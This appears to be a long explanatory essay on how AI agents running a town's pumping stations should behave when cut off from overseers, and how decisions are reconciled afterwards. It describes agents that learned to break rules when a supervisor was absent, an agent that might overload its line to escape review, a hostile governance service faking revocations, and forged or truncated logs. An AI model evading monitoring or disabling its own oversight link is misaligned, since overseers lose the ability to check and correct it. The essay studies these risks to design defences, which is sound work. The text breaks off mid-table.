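Existing rules are least clear about who is responsible. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that responsibility for lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not the software. That does not settle which person is responsible. In the case of the scattered tanks, Just Security finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm then broke the laws of war. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's bill would require weapons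 to keep the data and logic behind their choice of targets. An investigator could use these records to tell whether the order was bad or the weapon departed from it.

The duty manager can fairly be held responsible for an instruction only if the station's agent follows it. The town can test whether it does by disconnecting station 3 on a quiet morning, with a full tank and a technician on site, and watching what the agent does.

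## When someone cuts the connection on purpose

The fallbacks described so far mostly suit a connection that fails by accident. If someone cuts it on purpose, the fallback also determines what that person gains.

Suppose a thief can plant false chlorine orders at station 3, payable to a company the thief controls. If the approval check fails open, the thief can cut the line to get those orders through unchecked. If it fails closed, cutting the line doesn't help the thief, but an extortionist could do it to halt the station's orders and perhaps its pumps. The choice of default therefore affects how many outages the town will have as well as how much harm each one does.

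### The cost rule under attack

Under the expected-cost rule, the agent at station 3 should place a routine chlorine order during an accidental outage, at an expected cost of $50 against $99.90 for holding it. Suppose instead that somebody cut the line on purpose, and that the centre would refuse one in a hundred of the orders that come up in such an outage, rather than one in a thousand. The expected costs become

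placing the order: 0.01 × $50,000 = $500

holding the order: 0.99 × $100 = $99

The agent should now hold it.

Usually the agent can't tell why the line is down, so q has to be an average over the possible causes. If a share s of outages is deliberate, and the centre would refuse a share d of the orders that come up in those, then

q = (1 − s) × 0.001 + s × d

The decision changes when q reaches just under 0.2%. With d at 1%, that happens when about 11% of outages are deliberate. But someone who cuts the line to get bad orders through will have prepared some. If nine in ten orders in a deliberate outage are bad, the decision changes when only one outage in 900 is deliberate. A town with ten outages a year would see a deliberate one every 90 years on average at that rate, so it can't tell from its own records whether deliberate outages are that common.

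Records of accidental outages are also misleading because accidents happen at random times, while an attacker can choose the moment when the town's default does most harm. The thief can wait until a false order is ready, and the extortionist can wait until the tank is low. Figures for backup lines are misleading too if they assume the lines fail independently, because a saboteur who wants both down will cut both.

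The record also depends on the default in force at the time. A town that has always failed closed may never have had a thief cut a line, because thieves had no reason to. Its record is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if it switched to failing open.

### Browsers that accepted silence

Web browsers have already faced this problem. A secure website identifies itself with a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. When ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011) appeared, a certificate typically lasted a year or two. If someone steals the site's secret key in that time, the authority can revoke the certificate, but this protects users only if news of the revocation reaches their browsers.

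In 2012 all the major desktop browsers checked with the certificate authority's server that a certificate was still valid. If the server didn't respond, they accepted the certificate anyway, a fail-open behaviour that engineers called "soft-fail".

Browser makers had good reasons to accept certificates that their browsers could not check. The login page of a hotel's wireless network is often a secure page, but until the guest signs in, the network blocks all other traffic, including the browser's request to the certificate authority. A browser that required a reply could never open the login page. Requiring a reply would also have made each authority's server a single point of failure for every site the authority had certified. According to Dark Reading's *Solving The SSL Certificate-Revocation Checking Shortfall*, browser makers also feared that users would leave the first browser to refuse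 unchecked certificates for a less strict one.

Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, explained why the revocation check was nearly useless in a 2012 post on his blog ImperialViolet, *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL*. A thief with a stolen key must intercept the traffic between the user and the site, and from that position can usually also block the browser's query to the certificate authority. Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Even a successful check was slow, taking about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average, and it revealed to the authority which sites people were visiting.

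Ralph Holz objected on a mailing list that the checks still worked unless the attacker could suppress a user's traffic at the gateway. Langley (2012), in *State of SSL-brokenness*, answered that it was hard to imagine an attacker who could intercept a user's traffic to a website but not the revocation check, since the user's internet provider carries both. GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* argues, similarly to Holz, that not every attacker is so well placed. That is true, and it matters more for the town than for a browser, because many of the permissions the centre withdraws will concern contaminated batches and changed prices, with no attacker involved. A fail-open check catches those whenever the line is up, but it offers little protection against the thief.

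Chrome replaced the online check with a list of revoked certificates, sent to every browser in advance through its normal update system. An attacker can block these updates too, but must do so continuously from the moment the authority revokes the certificate, whereas an online check only has to be blocked during the attack. The list's coverage was limited to what ImperialViolet (2014) called "some high-value revocations". Even so, when the Heartbleed bug forced many revocations that year, Langley advised users in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) that switching on the online check would make them no safer.

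By 2025 the industry had largely accepted this view. Firefox began giving its desktop users a compressed list meant to cover all published revocations. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, shut down its servers for online checks in August 2025 and now publishes lists instead.

Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. The longest permitted lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and is due to fall to 100 in 2027 and 47 in 2029. Since January 2026, Let's Encrypt has offered everyone the option of 160-hour certificates, which are effectively leases. A thief who blocks every message about a stolen key could use it for up to 398 days under the old limit, but for less than a week with the shortest certificates.

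The town could copy both measures by sending each station a list of withdrawn suppliers every hour and letting approvals expire. It could also go further than the browsers by having each station hold all orders once its list is more than a day old. Otherwise, an attacker can restore the old fail-open behaviour by blocking the updates for long enough.

### A connection that only seems to work

An attacker who controls part of the oversight infrastructure doesn't need to cut the connection. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) studies this using SAGA, a published system for governing agents. SAGA's central service, the Provider, keeps a register of users and their agents and enforces each owner's rules on who may contact whom. To contact another agent, an agent gets a one-time key from the Provider,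 and the two agents use it to set up an access token. The token expires after a certain time or number of requests, and the agent must then go back to the Provider.

This protects against hostile agents but assumes that the Provider is honest. Laws and colleagues found six kinds of attack open to someone who has taken over parts of it. In the most relevant one, a hostile Provider discards an owner's order to revoke an agent and sends back a false acknowledgement. The owner sees a working connection and a successful revocation while the agent keeps running. A hostile Provider can also give extra keys to agents that aren't entitled to them, or block agents that are entitled to talk, which halts their work as a lost connection would. No heartbeat goes missing in any of these cases, so the methods for detecting lost contact don't detect them.

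They compare three defences with ordinary SAGA on the most common kind of request:

| Defence | How it works | Throughput compared with SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Several machines must agree on every decision, and 3f + 1 of them can tolerate f hostile ones | About 1% |
| Monitoring | A verifier outside the attacker's control compares the requests that came in with the changes in the database | About 95% |
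| Auditing | Users send test requests to which they already know the right answer | About 85% |

Replication prevents false decisions, while monitoring and auditing only detect them afterwards, when a forbidden contact may already have done damage. A hybrid version reserves the resource-intensive replication for the most privileged agents, and in the best case its response time is only twice SAGA's. Replication and auditing don't stop a hostile machine from leaking private data it is allowed to see.

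Auditing is the easiest to copy. In one of the tests, a user registers an agent, revokes it and then tries to reach it. If that works, the Provider is not carrying out revocations. Suppose an auditor makes m such checks every δ seconds, the Provider cheats on a random share a of requests, and a check always notices when it hits one. The expected time to discovery is then

δ / (1 − (1 − a)ᵐ)

With four checks every 15 seconds, a Provider lasts about 44 seconds if it cheats on a tenth of requests, about six minutes if it cheats on a hundredth, and about an hour if it cheats on a thousandth.

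The formula depends on the cheating being random. Laws and colleagues assume that the Provider can't tell an auditor from an ordinary user, and they advise auditors to imitate normal behaviour. But an attacker who wants to keep just one agent running needs to discard only that agent's revocation and can be honest with everybody else. Random audits would probably miss that. The centre would have to test the revocation it cares about, for example by trying to place a harmless order with station 3's withdrawn credential.

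### When the AI system gains from being alone

Insiders, or the AI system itself, may also benefit from a broken link. An agent trained to finish work may finish more of it when nobody is there to stop it.

Leike, Martic and colleagues tested a simple form of this in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small computer games that expose unsafe behaviour. In the "absent supervisor" game, an agent crosses a grid to a goal and loses a point for every step. A shortcut saves steps, but in half of the rounds a supervisor is present and the agent loses 30 points for using it. In the other half there is no supervisor and no penalty. The designers wanted the agent to avoid the shortcut in every round, so they also kept a hidden score that deducts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there. Two standard learning algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away.

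The agents learned from their rewards to follow the rule only when the supervisor was present, without any wish to escape supervision. The game assumes that an agent can see whether the supervisor is present but cannot change it. Station 3's agent might be able to do both, since it notices when replies stop and could overload the line with requests. If its training rewarded finished orders and penalised only the bad ones that somebody caught, overloading the line would increase its reward.

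The off-switch game reaches a more hopeful result from different assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suppose that the robot wants what the human wants but is unsure what an action is worth to the human. Call that worth U. Acting without asking gives the robot E[U], the average of the possible values, and switching itself off gives zero. Asking gives E[max(U, 0)], because the human stops the action unless U is positive. Since

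E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

the robot never loses by asking, and it gains whenever the action might turn out either good or bad. Such a robot would want the line repaired.

This argument for deferring to the human assumes that the human knows the utility U and judges correctly, that the robot is unsure of U, and that asking has no downside. A robot that is certain of U has a reason to bypass the human if asking causes even a slight delay.

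Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped one of these assumptions in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. The human in their model is still perfectly rational and shares the AI's aim, but doesn't know everything the AI knows. They found that the pair sometimes does best when the AI avoids the off switch.

An example with the pumps shows why. Suppose restarting a pump is worth these amounts to the town, in thousands of dollars, and all four cases are equally likely:

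| | Water main intact | Water main burst |
|---|---|---|
| **Tank low** | +10 | +2 |
| **Tank full** | +1 | −10 |

The agent sees only the tank, while the centre sees only the main. If the agent always asks before restarting, a centre that sees a burst main expects a restart to yield the average of +2 and −10, which is −4, so it refuses. When the tank is low, asking yields an average of 5, from 10 if the main is intact and 0 if the centre refuses. Restarting without asking yields an average of 6, from 10 if the main is intact and 2 if it has burst. The agent therefore serves the town better by restarting without asking, even though the centre made the right decision with the information it had.

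The remedy in this example is to send the tank reading with the request. The centre would then allow the restart even with a burst main, and asking would be worth 6 as well. Garber and colleagues warn that this doesn't always work. More communication never lowers the best result the two can achieve together, but a limited amount can lead the AI to defer less often. The centre also can't tell an agent that skips the request because the tank is low from one that skips it because it doesn't care for the answer.

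### What developers ask of an unsupervised model

Developers also give models instructions for these situations. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, distinguishes illegitimate control from an overseer's absence. If Claude has strong evidence that its legitimate overseers have lost control of it, for example because somebody has stolen the model, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down or retrained. When a person is unavailable during a long task, the behaviour Anthropic wants is closer to fail-operational. Claude should look for a way to ask somebody its question, prefer clear, easily reversed choices, and keep working in the meantime, with special care before anything destructive. It should also behave the same whether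 or not it thinks anyone is observing.

A model would find it hard to tell theft from an ordinary outage. A lost connection is not strong evidence of theft, and a competent thief would give the stolen model normal-looking instructions. Passivity is also more suitable for a model that writes code than for one that runs a pump.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its GPT models, on 29 October 2026. The company wants models to use judgement where instructions run out while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight", as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts it. The revision adds a principle on human oversight at the highest level, which no instruction in a conversation can override. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the model must:

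- cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it
- accept that its own judgement can be wrong even when it is confident
- never evade monitoring, directly or indirectly
- raise any objections through legitimate channels, where these exist

Most of this assumes that the agent can reach someone to cooperate with. If a storm brings down the line, it can't, and the duty not to evade monitoring gives little guidance on whether to order chlorine. The duty applies much more clearly to an agent that causes the outage, since overloading a line to cut off the centre would be indirect evasion. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights two other relevant rules. The model should flag evidence that somebody has compromised its oversight, and it should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step.

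He also quotes a rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. This is useful in an outage, because an agent whose overseers suddenly go quiet might reasonably suspect a test. However, a user can now override the rule on limiting side effects, which used to be at the highest level.

Both documents describe the companies' goals. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Researchers have also found that some models behave worse when they believe nobody is watching, which is the situation these rules are for.

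### Making disconnection unprofitable

The most dependable remedy is to put enforcement in a separate program that holds the supplier's password and that the agent can't reach. That program needs a way to check whose approval counts. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a register of named people and their public keys, which the software that carries out actions can read but not change. Adding or removing a person requires an approval signed by someone already on the register. The verifier rejects anything a person signs after being removed.

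This keeps the agent from approving its own orders, with or without a connection, but it doesn't account for changes the station hasn't heard about. If the town dismisses a manager an hour after the line fails, the station's copy of the register still lists that manager, and the station would accept their signature if someone brought it on a memory stick. Approvals that expire limit this risk to a few hours or days.

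Independent links make the connection harder to cut. With a radio link as well as a cable, a saboteur has to disable both, as long as the two are really separate. A single act of sabotage can disable two lines that share a trench or a power supply. Carlucci and colleagues found that ordinary variation in how people work can gradually erode the independence of safeguards. For example, a contractor might reroute the radio's traffic through the cable's router to save money. The agent should have no control over either link, or it could take down both.

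The third remedy is to choose defaults under which the agent gains nothing by being disconnected. A simple test is whether it may do anything while disconnected that it could not do while connected. The town's standing instruction fails this test. The centre reviews every chlorine order while the line works, but when the line fails, the agent may place one order of up to $600 without review. An agent that wanted to avoid review, or a thief who could influence it, would have a reason to break the connection.

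The town could close this gap by letting the agent place the same $600 order at any time without prior review, and checking it afterwards. The agent would then gain nothing by cutting the line, but the centre would lose advance review of small orders even when the connection is working. That seems a fair trade for orders from a fixed supplier at a fixed price. Alternatively, the town could keep the review and send a technician to the station whenever the agent uses the exception. This would cost money, but it would make the exception less attractive, and the technician would also notice a cut cable.

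Training can also give the agent a reason to cut the connection itself. If it rewards finished orders and counts held orders as failures, the agent benefits from any outage during which orders go through by default. Counting a correctly held order as a success removes that reason, though the agent may then hold too many orders.

A human attacker calls for slightly different precautions. An extortionist gains little if conventional controllers keep the pumps running while orders wait. Allowing the station to pay only one named supplier would leave little for a thief to gain. If there are signs of sabotage, such as a cabinet forced open or two separate links failing within a minute, the station could cancel its standing authority to order and leave the pumps alone. An attacker could fake those signs to stop a delivery, but delaying a routine order does far less damage than placing a bad one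 might.

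## Reviewing decisions after reconnection

In the earlier example of the contaminated chlorine, the line to station 3 failed at two o'clock and the centre withdrew its approval of the supplier at half past two. Suppose the agent used its standing authority to order $600 of chlorine from that supplier at three, and the line came back at four. Reconciliation is the work of comparing the two sides' records, settling conflicts like this one, and accepting or reversing what each side did. It has seven steps:

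1. **Hold new risky actions.** The pumps keep running, but the agent places no orders and sends no routine notices.
2. **Authenticate both sides.** The station and the centre each prove who they are.
3. **Exchange records.** The centre sends its withdrawals and stop orders first, and the station sends its log.
4. **Establish what happened.** The centre compares the log with records that the agent doesn't write.
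5. **Settle conflicts** between decisions that the two sides took separately.
6. **Accept or reject each decision.**
7. **Restore normal permission.**

The town should send the withdrawal before it restores permission. Otherwise, the agent could place a second order with the same supplier in the seconds before the withdrawal arrived. Authentication comes before any exchange because whoever cut the line could connect their own machine and pose as the centre. Each side should sign a fresh random number with its key so that an attacker can't get through by replaying a recording of an old exchange.

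Xu (2026), in *OpenAgenet*, describes a similar rule in a design for the registries that agents use to find one another. Before a suspended registry resumes, its identity, its scope of permission and the order of events must be confirmed again.

### What the station's log can prove

The centre needs to know whether anyone has altered the log. Many designs protect logs with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data and that changes if the data changes. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine, each row of the log contains a sequence number n, the hash of the previous row, and its own hash:

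hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, contentₙ)

Suppose somebody edits row 212 to change a $900 order to $600. The row no longer matches its own hash. If the forger corrects that hash too, the new hash doesn't match the copy in row 213. A program that recalculates the chain from the start will find the mismatch.

But a forger who controls the station can recalculate every row from 212 onwards, and the chain will still pass the check. Only an outside copy of the latest hash exposes this. The centre has a copy from two o'clock, so it can detect changes to earlier rows, but it has none for the two hours it most needs to check. A separate device at the station that the agent can't control could help by signing the latest hash every minute.

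As Shaw points out, a chain that has lost its newest rows also passes, because every remaining link is intact. If the station wrote 40 rows during the outage and a crash destroyed the last five, the centre would receive 35 correctly linked rows.

A hash chain also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which testers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a recorder for long-running agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The recorder protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that it receives every event.

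*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* argues that one authentic record can prove that an agent exceeded its permissions, if the list of permissions is complete. To show that the agent stayed within them, an auditor needs independent records that would have revealed any breach. For station 3, these could include the supplier's order book, the town's bank statement and the pump controllers' own counters. If the log contains one chlorine order and the supplier has two, the centre has found a discrepancy that checking the hashes would not reveal.

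### Why clocks cannot settle the order

The centre could try to settle the chlorine conflict by comparing timestamps. If each clock may be wrong by up to e, the centre can tell which event came first only if the timestamps are more than 2e apart. With an error of up to five minutes, it can be sure that a withdrawal stamped 2:30 came before an order stamped 3:00, but not that it came before one stamped 2:34.

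Even perfect clocks would not show whether the agent had ignored the withdrawal. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined "happened before" without using clocks:

1. If two events occur in the same process, the earlier one happened before the later one.
2. The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
3. If a happened before b, and b happened before c, then a happened before c.

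Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other in this sense, so neither could have influenced the other. The line was down between two and four o'clock and no message crossed it, so everything the station did in those hours is concurrent with everything the centre did. The agent therefore did not disobey the withdrawal, even though it ordered half an hour later.

Lamport also described a way to put all events in a single order. Each process keeps a counter, increases it at every event and sends its value with every message. A process that receives a higher value moves its own counter past it. With a fixed rule for ties, such as putting the lower station number first, all processes arrive at the same order. This lets several computers process the records identically, but the order of concurrent events is arbitrary, so it is no basis for deciding whose action should stand.

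Messages may also arrive out of order after reconnection. In Xu's example, a receiver that has applied item 100 and then gets item 102 should store 102 and wait for 101. If item 101 withdraws a supplier and item 102 updates that supplier's prices, an agent that applied 102 first would order from the withdrawn supplier at the new price.

### Coda's replay log

Computer scientists worked on reconciliation long before there were AI agents, because people wanted to use laptops away from the office. *Disconnected Operation in the Coda File System* (Kistler and Satyanarayanan, 1992) describes a system in which a laptop stores copies of the files its user is likely to need. While disconnected, the laptop acts as the file server and records every change in a replay log, along with the version of each file involved.

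On reconnection, the server locks the files, checks each change against the current versions and access rules, and applies either all the changes or none. Other updates to that part of the file store wait until it finishes. After a few hours of offline editing or programming, the process typically took about a minute.

The server repeats checks that the laptop has already made, because only servers are trusted in Coda. The centre should likewise repeat the station's checks. For example, it should check whether an order was within the agent's authority, even if the station's software recorded that it was.

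When both sides have changed the same file, Coda rejects the whole replay, including unrelated changes. It saves the log so that the user can compare it with the server's files and replay all or part of it. Rejecting everything is tolerable for files because the changes have not yet reached anyone else. If the centre did the same at the waterworks, its records would show no chlorine order while the supplier was loading the lorry. The centre must therefore record every action that took place, including those it rejects.

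Coda keeps its log short by replacing the earlier record when a user saves a file again, which would also be a mistake here. If an agent raised the chlorine dose too far at 2:40 and restored it at 3:10, the log would contain only the restored dose, although people had drunk the water in between. Coda's rule for a full log is better: it accepts no more changes until the laptop reconnects. The station could apply that rule to orders, but not to pumping.

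Kistler and Satyanarayanan examined a year of changes on an older file system with more than 400 users and found that conflicts between users would probably be rare. In over 99% of changes, the person making the change was also the last person to have changed that file or directory. The chance that two people changed the same one less than a day apart was at most 0.75%. But these users mostly edited their own files. The town's shared budget and supplier list would produce more conflicts because all four stations and the centre depend on them.

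### Bayou's checks and merge procedures

Bayou, a storage system that researchers at Xerox described in 1995, resolves more conflicts without human help. Each write has three parts: the change, a dependency check and a merge procedure. The check is a database query with an expected result, and the merge procedure is a small program that runs if the actual result differs.

In the researchers' example, a user books a meeting room for half past one. The check looks for overlapping bookings and passes if it finds none. If somebody has taken the room, the merge procedure tries three o'clock and then half past nine the next morning. If neither is free, it puts the request in an error log for a person to deal with.

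The agent's chlorine order could have the same three parts:

| Part | For the chlorine order |
|---|---|
| Change | Order $600 of chlorine from supplier A |
| Check | Is supplier A approved, and does the order fit the budget? The expected answer is yes |
| Merge procedure | Cancel with supplier A if it still accepts cancellations, then order from supplier B if B is approved and charges no more than $600. Otherwise, refer the order to the duty manager |

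At three o'clock the station runs the check on its own copy of the records. Supplier A is on the list, so the order goes out. At four the centre runs the same check on its copy, in which supplier A was removed from the list at half past two. The check fails and the merge procedure runs. Supplier A accepts cancellations for two hours, which leaves an hour to cancel and order from supplier B.

A Bayou write remains tentative until one designated server, the primary, commits it and fixes its place in the order. Until then, other servers may undo it and reapply it in a different order, and the room calendar shows the booking in grey. The primary also rechecks the user's access rights and rejects the write if the user has since lost permission. If the centre acted as the primary, its withdrawals of permission would take precedence over anything the station had done before they reached it.

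However, Bayou can undo a write because the write changes only a database. The chlorine order has already reached another company, so the merge procedure needs a compensating action, in this case a cancellation. The order could be tentative only if the supplier agreed to hold it until the centre confirmed it, which would delay the chlorine by the length of the outage.

The merge procedure also spends money without anyone reviewing it at the time. In Bayou, programmers write these procedures as templates, and the software fills in the details for each write. The town should do the same, because an agent that programmed its own check could leave out the question about approval.

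### Whose decision should stand

Some software settles a conflict by keeping whichever change has the later timestamp. In this case, that rule would keep the order for contaminated chlorine. It would also favour any station whose clock ran fast.

The centre's decision could instead stand whenever it conflicts with the agent's. That works well in the chlorine case, because the centre had the important information, but badly when the station had it. Suppose the centre decided at half past two to leave station 3's pumps off, based on a tank reading from before the line failed, while the agent restarted them because the tank was nearly empty. The centre should check the station's readings before it overrules the agent.

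People's decisions therefore need review too. The safety analysis by Carlucci and colleagues includes a condition for cases where staff see only what automated tools have filtered for them and losses follow. The organisation must then reassess the staff's decisions against the original data and reverse any they would not have made with full information. The centre's staff are in a similar position during an outage, and may send water tankers to a district that still has water.

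The centre now decides what happens to the chlorine order, and it will want to cancel it. Whether the agent was allowed to place the order is a separate question that depends on the standing instruction. The agent had permission, even though the order was a mistake, because the order met all the instruction's terms and the station could detect no cancelling condition.

| | The centre wants to keep the result | The centre wants to reverse it |
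|---|---|---|
| **The agent had permission** | Accept the action | Reverse it and consider narrowing the standing instruction |
| **The agent had no permission** | Keep the result, record the breach and find out how it happened | Reverse it, record the breach and suspend the permission the agent misused |

### Does later approval make an act authorised?

Suppose a software fault had let the agent exceed its limit and order $900 of chlorine, and the centre was glad to have the chlorine. The centre could approve the order at a quarter to five. In contract law, an organisation can often ratify a deal that its representative made without authority, and the deal then binds the organisation as if it had agreed beforehand.

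Ratification may settle whether the town has to pay, but the software still let through an order that nobody had authorised. The log should show both that the order was unauthorised at three and that the centre accepted it at a quarter to five. If the later approval replaced the first entry, the town would decide how much authority to give its agents using records that understate how often they exceed their limits. Training that rewarded every accepted order would also teach the agent to place orders first and seek approval afterwards.

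Late approvals are also weak evidence that the agent was right, because the reviewer is now deciding whether to reverse the action. Refusing an unnecessary chlorine order at three would have saved $900. Cancelling it at a quarter to five might recover only $700 and take an hour of somebody's time, and the station will use the chlorine eventually. A reviewer who would have refused the order might now let it stand. The centre should ask reviewers whether they would have approved the action on the information available at the time, and also what should happen to it now.

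If every unauthorised act on a strict record counts against the agent or its designers, the designers may make the agent hold every action, even when it sees an emergency that nobody planned for. When a breach turns out to have been sensible, the town can reduce the pressure to be this cautious by widening the standing instruction before the next outage.

### Approving a request that has waited

A request held during an outage can be out of date by the time someone reviews it. Suppose the agent at station 3 prepares a $2,000 chlorine order at 2:20 and a reviewer approves it at 5:30. By then the other stations may have spent the money, or a technician may have brought chlorine by van.

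An approval should therefore include conditions that the software checks immediately before it acts. Bayou's designers give the example of a user who wants to transfer $100 from an account containing $150. The software should check that the balance is at least $100, because checking that it is still exactly $150 would block the transfer unnecessarily after any small change. For the chlorine, the condition should be that $2,000 remains in the budget, even if the total has changed since 2:20.

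An AI system should not automatically resubmit old requests when it reconnects. In Xu's design, requests that a service rejected during a suspension stay rejected when the suspension ends. The sender has to confirm them again, using the original request number and the current state of affairs. Keeping the same number prevents duplicates. If the agent asked every ten minutes for two hours and gave each attempt a new number, the centre would receive a dozen identical orders, and a reviewer might approve two of them.

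Approvals can also arrive late. If the centre approved an order at 1:59 and the message reached the station at 4:00, the station should ask again.

### The review backlog

Suppose all four stations lost contact, their agents produce 30 decisions an hour that need review, and the centre's staff can review 40. After two hours, 60 decisions are waiting. New ones keep arriving at 30 an hour, so only the spare capacity of ten an hour reduces the backlog, which takes

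60 / (40 − 30) = 6 hours

to clear. The staff would finish at ten in the evening. In general, if a decisions arrive each hour, the staff can review c an hour, and the outage lasts T hours, the time is aT / (c − a).

| Change to the example | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|
| None | 6 hours |
| Staff can review only 35 an hour | 12 hours |
| Each decision from the outage takes twice as long to review | 12 hours |
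| Extra staff raise capacity to 60 an hour | 2 hours |
| Agents produce only 15 new decisions an hour | 2.4 hours |
| Agents produce no new decisions | 1.5 hours |

A centre that runs near capacity on an ordinary day recovers very slowly from an outage. With 39 decisions arriving each hour, the backlog from a two-hour outage would take 78 hours to clear. Waymo's queue of confirmation requests in San Francisco came from a surge in demand rather than an outage, but the arithmetic is similar.

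Carlucci and colleagues propose that when an agent works faster than its overseers can respond, the system should slow the agent down or hold back its outputs until the overseers catch up. Slowing the agent shortens the backlog only if the agent makes fewer decisions in total, because someone still has to review the held outputs.

Review quality may also suffer. Six hours at full capacity means 240 reviews, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment were already missing more of the dangerous commands after fifty prompts.

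The sequence in which staff review decisions can determine whether the review is useful. The agent placed its chlorine order halfway through the outage, after about 30 other decisions. If staff work from oldest to newest, they reach the chlorine order at 4:45, 15 minutes before the supplier stops accepting cancellations. If they handle new requests first because agents are waiting for answers, they have time for only ten old decisions an hour and reach the chlorine order at seven.

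Staff would do better to begin with decisions that are still causing harm, such as a wrong dose or a mistaken notice that people are following. Decisions with a deadline come next, including orders the centre can still cancel and held requests that a station needs answered soon. A pump speed that the agent has since changed back can wait. To choose between two decisions, staff can multiply the estimated chance that a review would change anything by the harm another hour's delay would add, then divide by the time the review would take. They can start with the decision that scores higher.

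The agent should not set these priorities, since it could label a bad order as routine. The program that carried out the action can supply the action's type and amount. Staff should also check a few randomly chosen low-priority decisions early, in case the routine ones contain an unexpected problem.

### Automatic resumption and a stop that only a person can lift

Permission can return automatically once the records agree, or it can wait for a person. *Constellation* (Spannagel, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026) describes laboratory control software that requires a person to restore permission. Each instrument has its own program, and the programs exchange heartbeats without a central server. If an essential instrument such as a power supply reports a fault or stops sending heartbeats, the other programs shut their equipment down in a controlled way and enter a state called SAFE. A program with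 its own fault enters a state called ERROR, in which the condition of its equipment is unknown.

In both cases, only an operator's command can end the stop. The program then returns to an early stage of its start-up sequence, so the operator has to bring the equipment back into use step by step. This gives somebody a chance to find the fault before it happens again, but measurement time is lost. The same rule could leave homes without water if it were applied to the pumps at a pumping station.

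It would also be impractical after every short break. When lost heartbeats come in clusters, as in the earlier example, each station raises an alarm about every 67 minutes, or about 86 a day across four stations. An operator who had to lift that many stops would soon do it without checking. Constellation lets its users decide which losses justify a stop. If an auxiliary temperature sensor stops reporting, the experiment can continue, and the software marks the data as degraded.

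The town could divide its permissions in a similar way:

| Permission | How it returns |
|---|---|
| Pump speed, within the controllers' limits | The agent never loses it |
| Routine orders after a short break | Automatically, if the log passes its checks and matches the supplier's records |
| Routine orders after a long break | When the staff have reviewed the orders from the outage |
| Larger orders and routine notices | When the duty manager restores it |
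| Any permission except pump speed, if the records disagree or there are signs of sabotage | When the duty manager restores it after an investigation |

Before resuming automatically, the station should wait until the line has been steady for some time, because it may come back for a minute and fail again. If reconciliation stops halfway, both sides should be able to continue from the last item they finished. Xu does this by saving the receiver's position and making repeated items harmless. The station must also obey any outstanding stop order before it acts on renewed permission. If the centre tried to stop the agent at ten past two and the message never arrived, the station has to receive and obey it before anything else when the line returns at four.

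Carlucci and colleagues would require much more once harm has occurred. One of their conditions applies when an agent has caused losses by taking safety-relevant actions faster than its overseers could detect them or intervene. The organisation must then halt the agent, audit everything it did while oversight was inadequate and remedy the harm. Before the agent resumes, the organisation must also change the design to prevent another such gap.

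An outage fits that description because nobody at the centre could intervene for two hours. If contaminated chlorine reached the town's pipes, the centre would halt the agents and leave the pumps to the conventional controllers. With all four agents halted, the staff could review the 60 decisions in an hour and a half. Changing the design could take far longer, since adding a second line to each station might take months. The town could argue that withdrawing the agents' authority to order during outages closes the gap in the meantime.

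Carlucci and colleagues did not test these conditions in a working organisation, and a strict halt after every loss, however small, would probably be excessive for a waterworks. The conditions are still a useful list of what an audit should cover. If people have relied on unverified work, the audit has to trace everything that depended on it, such as doses the agent calculated from the strength of the new chlorine. If an agent used more permission than its task required, the organisation must also remove any accounts the agent created and revoke any credentials it obtained. Otherwise, an agent that opened an account with an unapproved supplier during the outage could use that account again after the centre had cancelled the order.

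## Reversing actions the overseer rejects

To cancel the agent's chlorine order, the centre can ask the supplier. Reversing the agent's actions is harder when it took several steps during the outage and some depend on others.

### The saga method

Database researchers had a similar problem in the 1980s. A database normally treats a job as one transaction, which either happens completely or leaves no trace. A job that runs for hours ties up the records it uses and delays everyone else's shorter jobs. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of short transactions, which they called a saga. Each step has a compensating action, and the database guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating actions make up for the steps that did. If T stands for a step and C for its compensating action, a saga whose fourth step fails runs as

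T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄ fails, C₃, C₂, C₁

The disadvantage is that other people can see and use the result of each step as soon as it finishes, before anybody knows whether the whole job will succeed.

The centre rejected work that station 3 had already completed, although no step had failed. The method still applies as long as the station keeps its compensating actions ready until the centre has reviewed everything.

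Suppose the town had also let the agent adjust the chlorine dose and send routine notices in approved wording. At 3:00 the agent orders $600 of chlorine. Because a delivery is on the way, it no longer needs to ration its stock, so at 3:10 it switches to a higher dosing schedule. At 3:20 it tells residents that their water may taste of chlorine that evening. At 4:00 the centre rejects the order because the batch is contaminated, which removes the reason for both the higher dose and the notice.

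| Step | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
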